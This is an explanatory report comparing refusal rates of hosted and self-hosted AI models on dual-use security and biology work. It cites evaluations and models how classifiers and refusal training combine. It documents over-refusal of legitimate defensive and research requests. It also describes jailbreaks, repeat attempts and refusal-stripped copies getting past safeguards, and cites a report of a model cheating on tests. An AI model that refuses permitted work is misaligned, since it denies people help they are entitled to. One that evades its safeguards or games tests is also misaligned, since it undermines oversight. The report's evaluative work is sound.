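# Refusals in hosted and locally run AI models: security and other dual-use work

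## What decides whether a model refuses a request?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, refuse some requests. The word "refusal" here covers both cases where the model itself declines and cases where the company that runs it blocks the request. Refusals are hardest to get right in dual-use work, where the same methods or knowledge can be used to protect or to harm. Examples include analysing malicious software and answering detailed questions about a pathogen. A refusal in such work may stop either an attacker or someone whose job is to keep attackers out.

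How often users meet refusals depends on the model and on where it runs. A hosted model runs on servers controlled by its developer or a partner company, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download, run and alter these weights. A self-hosted or local model is an open-weight model that somebody runs on machines they control.

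### One request in two settings

Suppose a company finds an unfamiliar script on one of its servers. An incident responder, whose job is to contain break-ins, pastes the script into an AI model and asks what it does, which machines it contacts and how to find other copies. These are routine questions in defensive work, but a criminal who obtained the script might ask them too, in order to repair or use it.

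On a hosted service, whether a model refuses a request can depend on the account that sends it. Some companies block fewer requests from users who prove their identity and purpose. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, for instance, puts malware analysis and incident response in a tier called Defense Access. Organisations can apply for it, as can individuals on a paid plan. The account's history can also matter. OpenAI runs additional automated checks when an account has recently sent a high volume of cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flag as potentially risky. With some models, those checks may then run on every request from the account, whatever its subject. An incident responder who sends dozens of questions about malware in a day could easily trigger them.

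The request next goes through an input classifier, a separate program that scores requests and blocks those above a threshold. Anthropic trains the cybersecurity classifiers around its model Claude Fable 5 to distinguish four kinds of use: prohibited, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign. It counts reverse engineering malware as benign but prohibits developing, modifying or debugging it. The responder's question is therefore permitted, though a prohibited request may begin with the same pasted file. Anthropic still expects to block some benign work, because it deliberately sets the classifiers to stop requests that do not look clearly safe. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a developer can have the service retry a declined request on another Claude model, which for some subjects means a less capable one.

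If the request passes, the model reads it, and its training affects whether it refuses. Developers first train a language model to predict text, which gives it no settled habit of declining requests. They then train it further on requests paired with preferred responses, or reward it for responses that a grader rates highly. In refusal training, the preferred response to a harmful request is to decline. This shifts the model's weights so that it is more likely to decline requests resembling those that drew a refusal in training, rather than giving it a list of forbidden topics. A defender's question about a malicious script resembles those requests quite closely, so the model is more likely to decline it too. The outcome can also vary between attempts. In tests for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that the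 open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, and that a small number of repeat attempts got past the refusals.

How readily a model refuses seems to depend more on the developer's choices in later training than on the model's size. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that refusal behaviour varied less within model families, across several generations and sizes, than between families. The families it studied, such as Llama and Qwen, have weights that anyone can download.

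A provider can still block an answer after the model has begun to write it. A classifier may score the output as it appears, and if this leads to a refusal, Anthropic tells developers to discard any text they have already received. Monitoring comes later and looks for patterns across many requests. OpenAI says in *Cybersecurity checks* that it may temporarily withdraw access to its most cyber-capable models once suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If a customer has not given each of its end users a separate identifier, the whole organisation may lose access, so one user might be refused because of a colleague's requests.

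If the responder instead downloads an open-weight model and runs it on a company server, the script goes straight to the model. There is no account to check, no classifier screens the question or the answer, and no outside company keeps a record. Only the model's trained tendency to refuse remains, unless the user adds another safeguard. For example, OpenAI publishes two open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, that run on the user's own infrastructure and classify text according to a policy the user writes. A hospital that offers a local model to its staff might well want such a classifier, but whoever installs it can also remove it.

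A model's trained tendency to refuse is a model-level safeguard, present in every copy of the weights. Account checks, classifiers, monitoring and bans are system-level safeguards, which exist only where someone operates them. AISI points out that these require control over access to the model, which a developer gives up by publishing the weights. OpenAI reflected this distinction when it released its gpt-oss open-weight models by calling the accompanying document a model card instead of a system card. It also told developers that in some contexts they would need extra safeguards to replicate the protections in its own API and products.

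### Four arrangements that share a name

A model's name is not enough to determine which requests it will refuse, because the same name can refer to quite different combinations of safeguards.

| Arrangement | In the weights | Around the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model on its developer's service | The developer's refusal training | The developer's account checks, classifiers and monitoring |
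| Open-weight model on its developer's service | The developer's refusal training | Whatever the developer runs there |
| The same weights at a third-party host | The same training, unless the host has altered the weights | Whatever the host runs, possibly nothing |
| The same weights, self-hosted | The same training, or almost none of it in a modified copy | Nothing, unless the user adds it |

A hosted service can refuse far more requests than its model would alone. The Chinese company DeepSeek runs an official service that adds what it calls a risk control system to models whose weights are public. The system compares each user's query with a list of keywords. When it finds a match, it sends the conversation to a second model for review against eleven written standards, and the service may then retract the answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports a test of the company's models with and without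 this system on 1,120 questions about discrimination, crime, harmful behaviour and ethics, half in Chinese and half in English. Risk control raised the rejection rate from 5.6% to 27.3% for R1 and from 8.1% to 25.4% for V3. These models are old by now, but the weights were the same with and without risk control, so the difference comes from the service.

Third-party companies that sell access to open-weight models make their own choices about how to run them. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model's name does not identify what a customer is buying, because hosts differ in price, speed, safety wrappers and how far they compress the weights to save computing power. In a sample from late 2025, 23 of 29 providers offered DeepSeek-V3.1. The study measured price, speed and reliability, but not how much refusals differ among those 23.

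Even a closed model may behave differently when used through a partner's service. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, Amazon's Bedrock platform does not yet support human review of automated safety flags, so most Bedrock customers cannot join the programme. A responder on Bedrock would stay under the standard safeguards, while a colleague with a direct account might not.

Using a local tool does not guarantee that the model is local. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, can also send requests to cloud models, as *OllamaDrama* (2026) describes. The user may see the same window in both cases.

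These distinctions matter for almost every published comparison. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai with American closed models. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models through their APIs, with the developers' classifiers switched on, and ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers without adding any safeguards. The tests fairly represent what each kind of user would encounter, but they compare setups as well as models. CAISI warns that Z.ai's own API or another host might give different results.

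### Putting the two levels together

A little arithmetic shows how much each level contributes. Let m be the probability that the model declines a request and s the probability that the system around it blocks the request. The user gets an answer only if the model answers and the system lets the answer through. If the two events are independent, that happens with probability (1 − m)(1 − s), and so

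probability of refusal = 1 − (1 − m)(1 − s).

In an invented example for requests like the responder's, m = 0.05 and s = 0.30, so the hosted refusal rate is 1 − 0.95 × 0.70 = 0.335. Self-hosting the same weights removes the system, which sets s to zero and leaves a rate of 0.05. In a copy modified to remove refusals, m is also close to zero, and so is the total refusal rate. With these numbers, most of the hosted refusals come from the service. Doubling m to 0.10 would double the self-hosted model's refusal rate but raise the hosted rate only to 0.37.

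The formula can also be used in reverse to estimate the share of responses that a filter withholds. DeepSeek's figures imply that risk control withheld about 23% of the responses that R1 alone would have given, since 1 − 0.727/0.944 is roughly 0.23. Outsiders can seldom calculate this for a closed model because they see only the total. Anthropic's API offers a partial view. It returns the same stop reason, "refusal", for a classifier's block and for the model's own refusal, but adds a category that names the classifier responsible.

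Independence is only an approximation. A trained tendency and a classifier are both likely to react to the same features of a request, so the system will often block what the model would have declined anyway. If ρ is the correlation between the model declining and the system blocking, the probability of refusal is lower than under independence by ρ√(m(1 − m)s(1 − s)). This follows from the identity for two layered defences in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026). The correction hardly matters for the invented numbers, because the hosted rate ranges only from 0.30, if the system blocks everything the model would decline, to 0.35, if the two never coincide.

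Overlap matters far more for harmful requests that slip through. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested two language models as judges meant to stop dangerous actions by AI agents. Each judge missed 10.5% of the dangerous actions. Together they would have missed 1.1% if their errors were independent, but they missed 5.2%. A layer of fixed rules paired with one of the judges missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their errors were independent. Refusal training plus a language-model classifier probably resembles the pair of judges more than the pairing of rules and a judge, though Yang did not test that combination.

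A harder problem is that safeguards can alter one another. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it assesses as higher risk. The account check therefore changes m as well as s. When Alotaibi and Ahmed stacked seven safeguards around small, older models, the stack refused 83% of harmless prompts, although results for the individual safeguards had suggested it would refuse 60%. A likely cause is that the safeguards run in sequence and some of them change the prompt before the next one processes it.

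### Helping an attacker, refusing a defender

All these safeguards can fail by helping an attacker or by refusing a defender. Refusing a legitimate request is called over-refusal. Adding layers makes helping an attacker less likely but over-refusal more likely. A harmful request succeeds only if every layer misses it, so if the layers are independent, the chance of success is the product of their individual chances of a miss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out this argument, which is the usual one for defence in depth. Over-refusal becomes more likely because any single layer can block a legitimate request.

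DeepSeek's test shows both effects. Risk control cut R1's unsafe answers from 25.2% to 8.5%, but it also cut the answers that the automated grader judged safe from 69.2% to 64.2% (calculated by subtraction). On balance, close to a quarter of the added refusals replaced answers judged safe. DeepSeek chose its questions for their risk, so the share would presumably be higher on a responder's ordinary working day, when nearly every request is legitimate.

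A refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests the testers used. OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of attempts to extract forbidden cyber assistance. A high rate is desirable there, but the same rate on responders' questions would make the model useless to them. The wording of the requests also matters. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 cyber requests that CAISI had written with an openly malicious purpose, but none of ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without any stated bad intent. Subject matter can affect the rate just as much. In *Unpredictable Safety* (Bugaud, 2026), the open-weight model Mistral Nemo 12B complied with every request for a surveillance design and with 26.7% of requests for help with trafficking.

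The share of responses that risk control withholds, s, also depends on the prompts. When DeepSeek's testers combined their questions with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals, R1 alone rejected 1.9% of the combined prompts and the full service rejected 87.3%. By the formula, risk control withheld about 87% of R1's responses to these prompts, up from 23% for the plain questions, although R1's weights were the same.

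## How often do hosted and self-hosted models refuse the same security work?

In mid-2026 the open-weight model GLM-5.2, running without added safeguards, refused most security requests that stated a malicious purpose but none of the technical attack tasks that stated no such purpose. At least one hosted American model, Claude Opus 4.7, refused such tasks so often that its testers could not finish their benchmark. These tests compare different models as well as different settings, so it is hard to say how much of this large difference comes from hosting.

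### CAISI's two tests of GLM-5.2

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. In an assessment completed on 8 July, CAISI judged it to be probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with cyber abilities similar to those of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. AISI placed it at about the same level on narrow cyber tasks. Both attackers and defenders would therefore lose useful help if GLM-5.2 refused their requests.

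CAISI self-hosted GLM-5.2 with Z.ai's recommended settings and compared the model's safeguards with those of the public API versions of Claude Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

One test used 30 single-message requests that covered planning attacks, developing exploits and payloads (the code that an exploit delivers), sabotage, and evading common defences. Because much cyber work is dual-use, CAISI gave every request a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose, which makes refusal the right response. Other AI models graded whether each answer fully complied. CAISI also checked each answer for relevant keywords, since a model may appear to comply without providing anything useful.

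GLM-5.2 refused most of these requests. CAISI then tried 30 public jailbreaks and selected the most effective one for each model. Even with its best jailbreak, GLM-5.2 fully complied with only a small percentage of requests, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed. The self-hosted model looks fairly well protected by this measure, but CAISI treats the results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse it because it did not test copies with their refusals removed.

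The other test used ten tasks from ExploitBench, a public benchmark. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must build the most powerful exploit it can. It works as an agent, writing code, running it, reading the result and deciding what to try next, for up to 300 messages. CAISI counted how many messages each model completed before it refused to continue or the service blocked it.

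GLM-5.2 never refused. A browser-security engineer may want this, because building an exploit shows how serious a flaw is. But a criminal could use the same exploit against people who have not yet installed the patch.

Even rare refusals matter in tasks this long. If a model had a 1% chance of refusing at each message, independently of the others, it would complete only about 5% of 300-message tasks (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Real refusals cluster, because a model that has accepted the first steps of a task will probably accept the next. Still, a service that checks every message has up to 300 chances to stop a single task.

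GLM-5.2 refused none of the ten tasks over as many as 3,000 messages, which suggests that it very rarely refuses work of this kind. This is weaker evidence about exploit development in general, since all ten tasks concerned the same piece of software. If the tasks were a random sample from a wider set, zero refusals in ten would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true refusal rate as high as 26%.

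### Why a stated purpose makes a difference

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2's safeguards do not fully prevent it from helping with offensive security work when the request isn't framed as openly malicious. This is consistent with refusal training, because a stated intention to harm someone is one of the clearest signals a model can learn from.

Technical work done by an agent contains few such signals. When a model works on V8, its input is mostly source code, crash reports and the output of its last command. An engineer repairing the flaw would also take many of the same steps, such as running a debugger. The instruction to build an exploit is visible throughout, but authorised security testers build exploits too.

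The subject of the requests cannot by itself explain the different results, because CAISI's 30 malicious requests also included exploit development. Besides differing in stated purpose, CAISI's test required a single answer, while ExploitBench gave the model tools and a long technical task. GLM-5.2 may also have treated ExploitBench as a harmless exercise because it looked like one.

Repeating the ten tasks with an added sentence saying that the user intends to break into other people's computers could separate these explanations. If GLM-5.2 then refused most of the tasks, stated malice would be the main trigger. If it still complied, the format of the work would probably matter more.

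Refusals that depend on a stated purpose mainly stop people who admit to a bad one, which attackers have little reason to do. But a defender who describes an attack in detail while asking for help might trigger a refusal by accident.

### The American models without their classifiers

CAISI's capability tests suggest that some of the hosted models' refusals come from system-level safeguards. CAISI tested versions of Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview with these safeguards switched off but their refusal training still active. It said it did this to reduce refusals and measure the models' full abilities, and it did the same for American closed models when it assessed Kimi K3, another open-weight model.

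ExploitBench lists 16 capabilities, from reproducing a crash to running arbitrary code, and scores a model by the share its exploits achieve. With only their refusal training in place, Opus 4.8 scored 38.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, compared with 21.4% for GLM-5.2. The American models' refusal training therefore did not stop them from doing a good deal of exploit development.

If the public versions of these models stop early on the same tasks, the classifiers and other checks around them are the more likely cause. In the earlier formula, m seems fairly low for all three models on this kind of work, and the large difference is probably in s. This is an inference from scores, though, and a model could refuse several tasks and still score well on the rest. The developers may also have supplied versions that differed from the public ones in other ways.

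A capability chart made with safeguards off shows what a hosted model can do, but a customer with an ordinary account may get much less. For GLM-5.2, the gap is smaller because CAISI added no system-level safeguards in either kind of test.

### What SaferAI and Irregular found

The nonprofit SaferAI published a second comparison in August 2026. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which draws on TechCrunch's reporting, GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's offensive cyber or dual-use biology tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

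An unfinished benchmark is strong evidence that a model refuses, but it makes the model's ability harder to compare with that of others. The Next Web puts GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. Opus 4.7 did not complete SaferAI's benchmark, so the cyber part of its comparison with GLM-5.2 cannot rest on a full run. CAISI avoided this problem by testing versions without the system-level safeguards, which most outside testers cannot get.

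It is also unclear whether Opus 4.7 itself declined SaferAI's tasks or a classifier blocked them. A customer gets no help either way, but the difference matters for the comparison with GLM-5.2, because a classifier's blocks don't show how the model would behave in a deployment without the classifier.

The Next Web does not say whether SaferAI used GLM-5.2 through Z.ai's API, through another host or on its own machines. If SaferAI used Z.ai's API, its result and CAISI's would together be the closest thing to a comparison of the same weights in two settings. GLM-5.2 would have refused no technical attack tasks in either setting, which would suggest that the developer's policy matters more than where the model runs. If SaferAI ran the weights itself, its result mainly confirms CAISI's.

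Other evidence suggests that hosting does not by itself produce refusals. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent identical biology prompts to 19 models, all through APIs, and found refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6%. A company that hosts a model can block requests, but it decides how much to block.

The security-testing company Irregular has examined GLM-5.2 and its successor. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (Irregular, 2026) reports tests of a self-hosted copy on short technical tasks, multistage attacks and open-ended searches for flaws in real software, but does not mention refusals. The model completed none of the multistage attacks, although it often got through reconnaissance or an early stage of exploitation. GLM-5.2 may therefore fail at an attack without refusing to attempt it.

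Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that Irregular tested GLM-5.3's officially released weights on 13 multistage attack scenarios based on real incidents. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. These results are consistent with CAISI's and SaferAI's, though Irregular tested a newer model on different tasks.

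Z.ai says it strengthened the safeguards for GLM-5.3. Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training affects the weights. If the screening and monitoring run on Z.ai's servers, Irregular's test of the released weights would not have included them. A customer of Z.ai's API might then get refusals that Irregular did not.

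The customer might also notice very little. Z.ai says it designed the safeguards to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate uses such as bug fixing, cybersecurity teaching and authorised testing. An attack scenario with no stated malicious purpose could easily pass as authorised testing.

Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, considers GLM-5.3's safeguards lax. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. These tests measured how well the models resist attempts to get around a refusal, not how often they refuse ordinary technical work. The results do imply that GLM-5.3 refuses some requests, perhaps the openly malicious ones that GLM-5.2 also tended to refuse.

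### What else differs between the two groups

The hosted and self-hosted models in these comparisons come from different developers, whose training choices alone could produce a large difference in refusals. Within one developer's family, refusal rates can stay close across generations. On a set of prompts about demographic groups, *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* measured refusal rates of 6.6% for Meta's Llama-2-7B and 8.6% for the much later Llama-3.1-8B. Security prompts might show a different pattern, but a comparison of Claude with GLM still needs to account for the difference in developer.

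Differences in ability also make refusal rates harder to compare. A model that gets stuck during reconnaissance never reaches the later steps of an attack, which may be the most likely to trigger a block. GLM-5.2 could be blocked less often than a stronger model even behind an identical classifier. Counting refusals per message as well as per task would help show when this happens.

Hosted and self-hosted copies of a model can also differ in numerical precision, because developers often store each weight as a 16-bit number and hosts may compress it to eight bits. CAISI ran an eight-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai appears to offer that version to its own users. CAISI reproduced Z.ai's published scores on a science test and a mathematics test, so a serious loss of ability is unlikely. Those tests do not measure refusals, however, so compression could still change how the model responds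 to borderline security requests.

The instructions that accompany a request may affect refusals more than precision does. Most services and local tools can place a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, before the user's message. Weidener and colleagues tried four alternative system prompts with five models on 36 of their biology prompts. The refusal rates of the two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of the other three changed by 26.7 to 86.7 points.

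System prompts could seriously distort a comparison of hosted and self-hosted models. A hosted service might add a system prompt that the customer cannot see, while a self-hosting user might write a very different one or none at all. If the model is as sensitive to the system prompt as the three non-Claude models in that test, the prompt could account for the whole difference in refusals. The effect might be smaller for security requests, but a tester would have to check.

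Weidener and colleagues interpret the stability of Claude's refusals as a sign that they come from Anthropic's API and not from the model's weights. They also note that 99.8% of Anthropic's clear refusals received the same reason code, which fits a small set of standard refusal messages. The API explanation is plausible because the system prompt might have little effect on a separate classifier. But thorough refusal training could also make a model refuse consistently in standard language. Weidener and colleagues could not test which explanation is correct without access to Claude's weights.

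The groups did not use the same tasks or definitions. CAISI's malicious requests, its exploit tasks, SaferAI's benchmark and Irregular's scenarios probably differ in how suspicious they look. For the 30 malicious requests, CAISI counts only full answers as compliance, so a partial answer does not count even if it helps the user. A reader cannot combine these results into one refusal rate for hosted models and another for self-hosted ones.

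### An experiment that would separate the causes

A tester could measure how hosting affects refusals by giving the same security prompts to identical weights on the developer's API, on a third-party host and on the tester's own machines. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have done this for security work. GLM-5.3 would be a good candidate because Z.ai has described safeguards that may exist only in its own service.

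The tester would first have to check that the weights are identical, since a shared name does not establish this. Li and colleagues point to Model Equality Testing, a statistical method that compares samples of answers to judge whether an API is running the expected model. In this experiment, the check should use harmless prompts, because blocked answers could make identical weights look different.

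The experiment would then keep the system prompt, settings and tools the same wherever the tester controls them. Each task would come in three versions, with a malicious purpose, a defensive purpose or no stated purpose. Weidener and colleagues built their biology prompts similarly, keeping the task the same and changing only the biological risk of its target. They ran every prompt five times on each model. Repeating prompts would be sensible here too, because refusals can vary between attempts.

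Several comparisons would separate the likely causes:

| Comparison | What could explain a difference |
|---|---|
| Developer's API and self-hosted copy | The developer's classifiers, monitoring and hidden instructions |
| Third-party host and self-hosted copy | The host's filters, hidden instructions, compression or changes to the weights |
| 8-bit and 16-bit self-hosted copies | Numerical precision |
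| Self-hosted copy with and without a classifier | The classifier |

As with DeepSeek's risk control system, the tester could use the refusal rates of the API and the self-hosted copy to calculate what share of the model's answers the service withholds. They should do this separately for each version of the tasks, since a service might block most requests with a malicious purpose and almost none with a defensive one.

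A higher refusal rate would not necessarily mean better protection. Youden's J, a measure that Weidener and colleagues use, would here be the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the refusal rate on legitimate ones. If hosting raised the first rate from 60% to 90% and the second from 5% to 35%, J would stay at 0.55. The service would stop more attackers, but its refusals of defenders would rise by the same 30 percentage points.

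The experiment would need far more than ten tasks. Suppose a self-hosted model refused none of ten tasks and the same model behind an API refused five. A sign test on the paired results gives a p-value of 0.06, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, so even this large difference would be inconclusive. A service that blocked an extra 5% of requests would add only one or two refusals in a set of 30 prompts, but about 15 in a set of 300.

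Some hosted services apply stricter checks to accounts that send many suspicious requests, so early prompts might change how the service treats later ones. The tester could randomise the order and divide the prompts among several accounts, with the provider's permission. Running every arm of the test in the same weeks would also help, because a service can change its filters without changing the model's name.

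DeepSeek's test of R1 with and without risk control is the closest existing comparison, but it did not focus on security work or include a third-party host. It does not show that Z.ai's service has a similar effect, or how often an incident responder would be refused there.

Outsiders cannot do the full experiment on closed models without the developer's help, because they cannot run the weights. CAISI has come closer than most by running Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on ExploitBench tasks with and without their system-level safeguards. If it counted refusals in both sets of runs, it could estimate how many come from the service and how many from the model.

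## Is the difference the same in biology and other hazardous subjects?

In biology, as in security, the self-hosted GLM-5.2 helps more readily than the hosted American models. CAISI asked the models a private set of sensitive biology questions, using the same set-up as in its cyber tests. GLM-5.2 answered much more often than the American models and in more detail, but less often than the other Chinese models. Public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, as they had with the malicious cyber requests.

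CAISI scored compliance and detail, but not accuracy, so a detailed but wrong answer about a pathogen would count as full compliance. This leaves more uncertainty about whether a model's answers would help an attacker in biology than it would in security, where ExploitBench tests whether an exploit works. A model whose developer had filtered hazardous biology out of its training data might score as highly compliant and still be of little use to an attacker.

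The Next Web reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's dual-use biology tasks. The model evidently declines some biology questions, since it answered fewer of CAISI's than rival Chinese models did. SaferAI's tasks may have looked more like ordinary research than CAISI's questions did.

### Some open-weight models refuse a great deal

Weidener and colleagues gave biology prompts to 19 models, which allows a wider comparison. Each prompt asks for help with a protein-design task. The target is a human protein in the benign version, and a toxin or a target from a tightly regulated pathogen in the dual-use version. A separate set of 15 prompts openly asks for something harmful, with no defensive or medical purpose, and any well-trained model should refuse nearly all of them.

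| Model | Weights | Benign prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | Open | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Closed | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | Closed | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 33.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Closed | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | Closed | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
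| GLM-5 | Open | 0.4% | 8.9% | 73.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Open | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |

Most of the open-weight models have among the lowest refusal rates, but one of them, Kimi K2.6, has the highest of all. GLM-5 behaves in biology much as its successor, GLM-5.2, does in security. It refused most of the openly harmful prompts but very few of the dual-use ones, even though both sets drew on the same pool of pathogens and toxins.

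Weidener and colleagues' figures for Kimi are hard to reconcile with CAISI's. CAISI ran Kimi K2.6 without system-level safeguards and found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models it tested. Weidener and colleagues found the opposite order, with Kimi refusing about ten times as many dual-use prompts as GLM-5. The two studies used different prompts, and Z.ai may have made GLM-5.2 stricter than GLM-5. But Weidener and colleagues reached every model through an API, so a filter at Kimi's host could also be responsible. A refusal rate above 90% on harmless human proteins looks more like the result of a crude filter than of a judgement about risk. Running the same prompts on a downloaded copy of Kimi K2.6 would probably show whether a filter caused the refusals.

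### Biologists on hosted services

Over-refusal in biology is well documented for hosted models. *BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI as agents with tools and data files. The benchmark has 61 routine tasks adapted from published research and 46 fictional tasks that conceal a hazard. Across 16 combinations of model and agent software, the models or their providers refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. The refusal rate was higher for routine tasks in nearly every combination.

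Two of the tasks show how this can happen. One asks for small proteins that would bind to a cobra toxin, which resembles antivenom development. The other asks how to produce a protein whose sequence is in an attached file, and that protein is toxic. The antivenom task contains the word "toxin", while the hazardous one looks like a routine laboratory request unless someone examines the file.

Most refusals came from filters that acted before the model reasoned about the task. Refusal rates for routine and hazardous tasks rose and fell together across the 16 combinations (a correlation of 0.91), which Wintermute and colleagues attribute to the filters reacting to the wording of the request. The excess refusals of routine tasks grew with the danger of the organism, at least across the lower three of the four biosafety levels. People with legitimate reasons to study serious pathogens therefore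 seem to face the most obstruction.

Asking models to judge whether a task was safe, instead of doing it, helped only a little. GPT-5.5 and Grok rejected 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, up from 13%. Filters blocked so many requests that this improvement is based on a small sample.

The routine tasks are not all harmless, and Wintermute and colleagues accept that a cautious developer might refuse some of them. Their team includes staff of LatchBio, whose platform ran the tests and which presumably prefers fewer refusals because it serves biologists. They restrict access to the full set of tasks for safety reasons, so outsiders can't easily check how routine the tasks are.

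Claude Opus 4.6 refused every dual-use request in Weidener and colleagues' prompts, so Opus 4.7 could not refuse more of them. But refusals of benign requests rose from 33.3% with Opus 4.6 to 76.6% with Opus 4.7. Refusal rates also varied by task. Averaged over four Claude models, Anthropic's service refused 10.1% of benign requests to predict a protein's structure and 83.6% of benign requests to design an enzyme. Grok 4.20 separated benign from dual-use prompts far better than any Claude model did, but it let through nearly a fifth of the dual-use ones.

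*Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), by Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick on bede.im, gives a small example of a refusal that a working biologist might get. They asked several models how a chemical treatment removes human DNA from a patient's sample so that sequencing can pick up the microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Its predecessor Opus 5 answered, as did four open-weight models. Quick, who wrote the question and knows the subject well, gave Opus 5 75%. The best answers from the open-weight models Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro got 85%, and DeepSeek's answer cost five cents.

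This test used only one question and one grader. It also ran the open-weight models on hosted services, so it did not test self-hosting. It does suggest that a biologist whose question is refused can sometimes get an equally good answer elsewhere for very little money. Constantinides also found the refusals erratic. In one week, Claude declined to explain a basic term from DNA sequencing but freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses. In a notice to users, Anthropic warns that the stronger safeguards on Opus 5.5 can sometimes flag work close to biology research.

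Moving to a local model does not guarantee fewer refusals either. For *BioRefusalAudit*, DeLeeuw (2026) ran small open-weight models on consumer hardware over a hackathon weekend. Two of them, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, flagged 83% to 87% of benign biology as hazardous. Both are much older and smaller than GLM-5.2, and the study is preliminary. Still, no provider's filter was involved, so the over-refusal must have come from the models or from how DeLeeuw prompted them.

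There is less evidence on chemistry, and most of it concerns illegal drugs. Weidener and colleagues cite an earlier test by Noever and McKee on controlled substances, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 73% of the questions and a Mistral model tried to answer all of them. Some of the models DeLeeuw tested refused questions about substances such as psilocybin, which is illegal but not very toxic, more often than questions about hazardous biology. Models may refuse partly because a subject is illegal or notorious, rather than because it could cause mass harm. Neither test shows much about how models would respond to an industrial chemist asking about a toxic solvent.

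### What the weights contribute

For biology, there are at least two partial measurements of how much a closed model refuses without its developer's filters. In both, most of the refusals came from the service rather than the model itself.

On the routine tasks, OpenAI's filter blocked 40% of attempts with GPT-5.5, and the model itself declined another 4%, or about 7% of the attempts that reached it (0.04/0.60). If the blocked attempts were no different from the rest, switching off the filter would cut the refusal rate from 44% to about 7%. The blocked attempts probably looked more suspicious, so the actual rate would be somewhat higher than 7%.

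The other measurement comes from SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). OpenAI gave SecureBio, an independent evaluator, versions of the model with its biology classifiers on and off. In one test, SecureBio asked for help getting dangerous sequences past the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. With the classifiers off, an early version refused 2.1% of these requests, although earlier OpenAI models had refused all of them in the same condition. With the full safeguards on, every version refused all of the requests.

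After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without classifiers. In the earlier formula, m rose from about 0.02 to 1, while the total stayed at 1 because the classifiers caught everything. A customer would have noticed no change. But if someone had run the early weights outside OpenAI's service, without the classifiers, the model would have refused almost none of these requests.

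SecureBio argues that the model's own refusals still matter on a hosted service, because an attacker may get past the classifiers and the company may switch them off for trusted users. It also shows that closed models are not necessarily better trained to refuse than open-weight ones. In this case, the training went from weak to strong within a few weeks.

### Requests from would-be terrorists

A benchmark from Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, covers explosives, improvised chemical weapons, firearms and attack planning. The benchmark's pilot put almost 2,500 prompts to 27 models, 23 open-weight and four closed (*AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, 2026). Each prompt was a single question in English with no follow-up. The pilot covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse the group has listed.

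The models refused outright in 57% of responses. In another 15%, they began with a refusal but then supplied the content, so counting these as refusals would overstate the protection. About a third of all responses gave an attacker usable help that they couldn't easily find with a web search.

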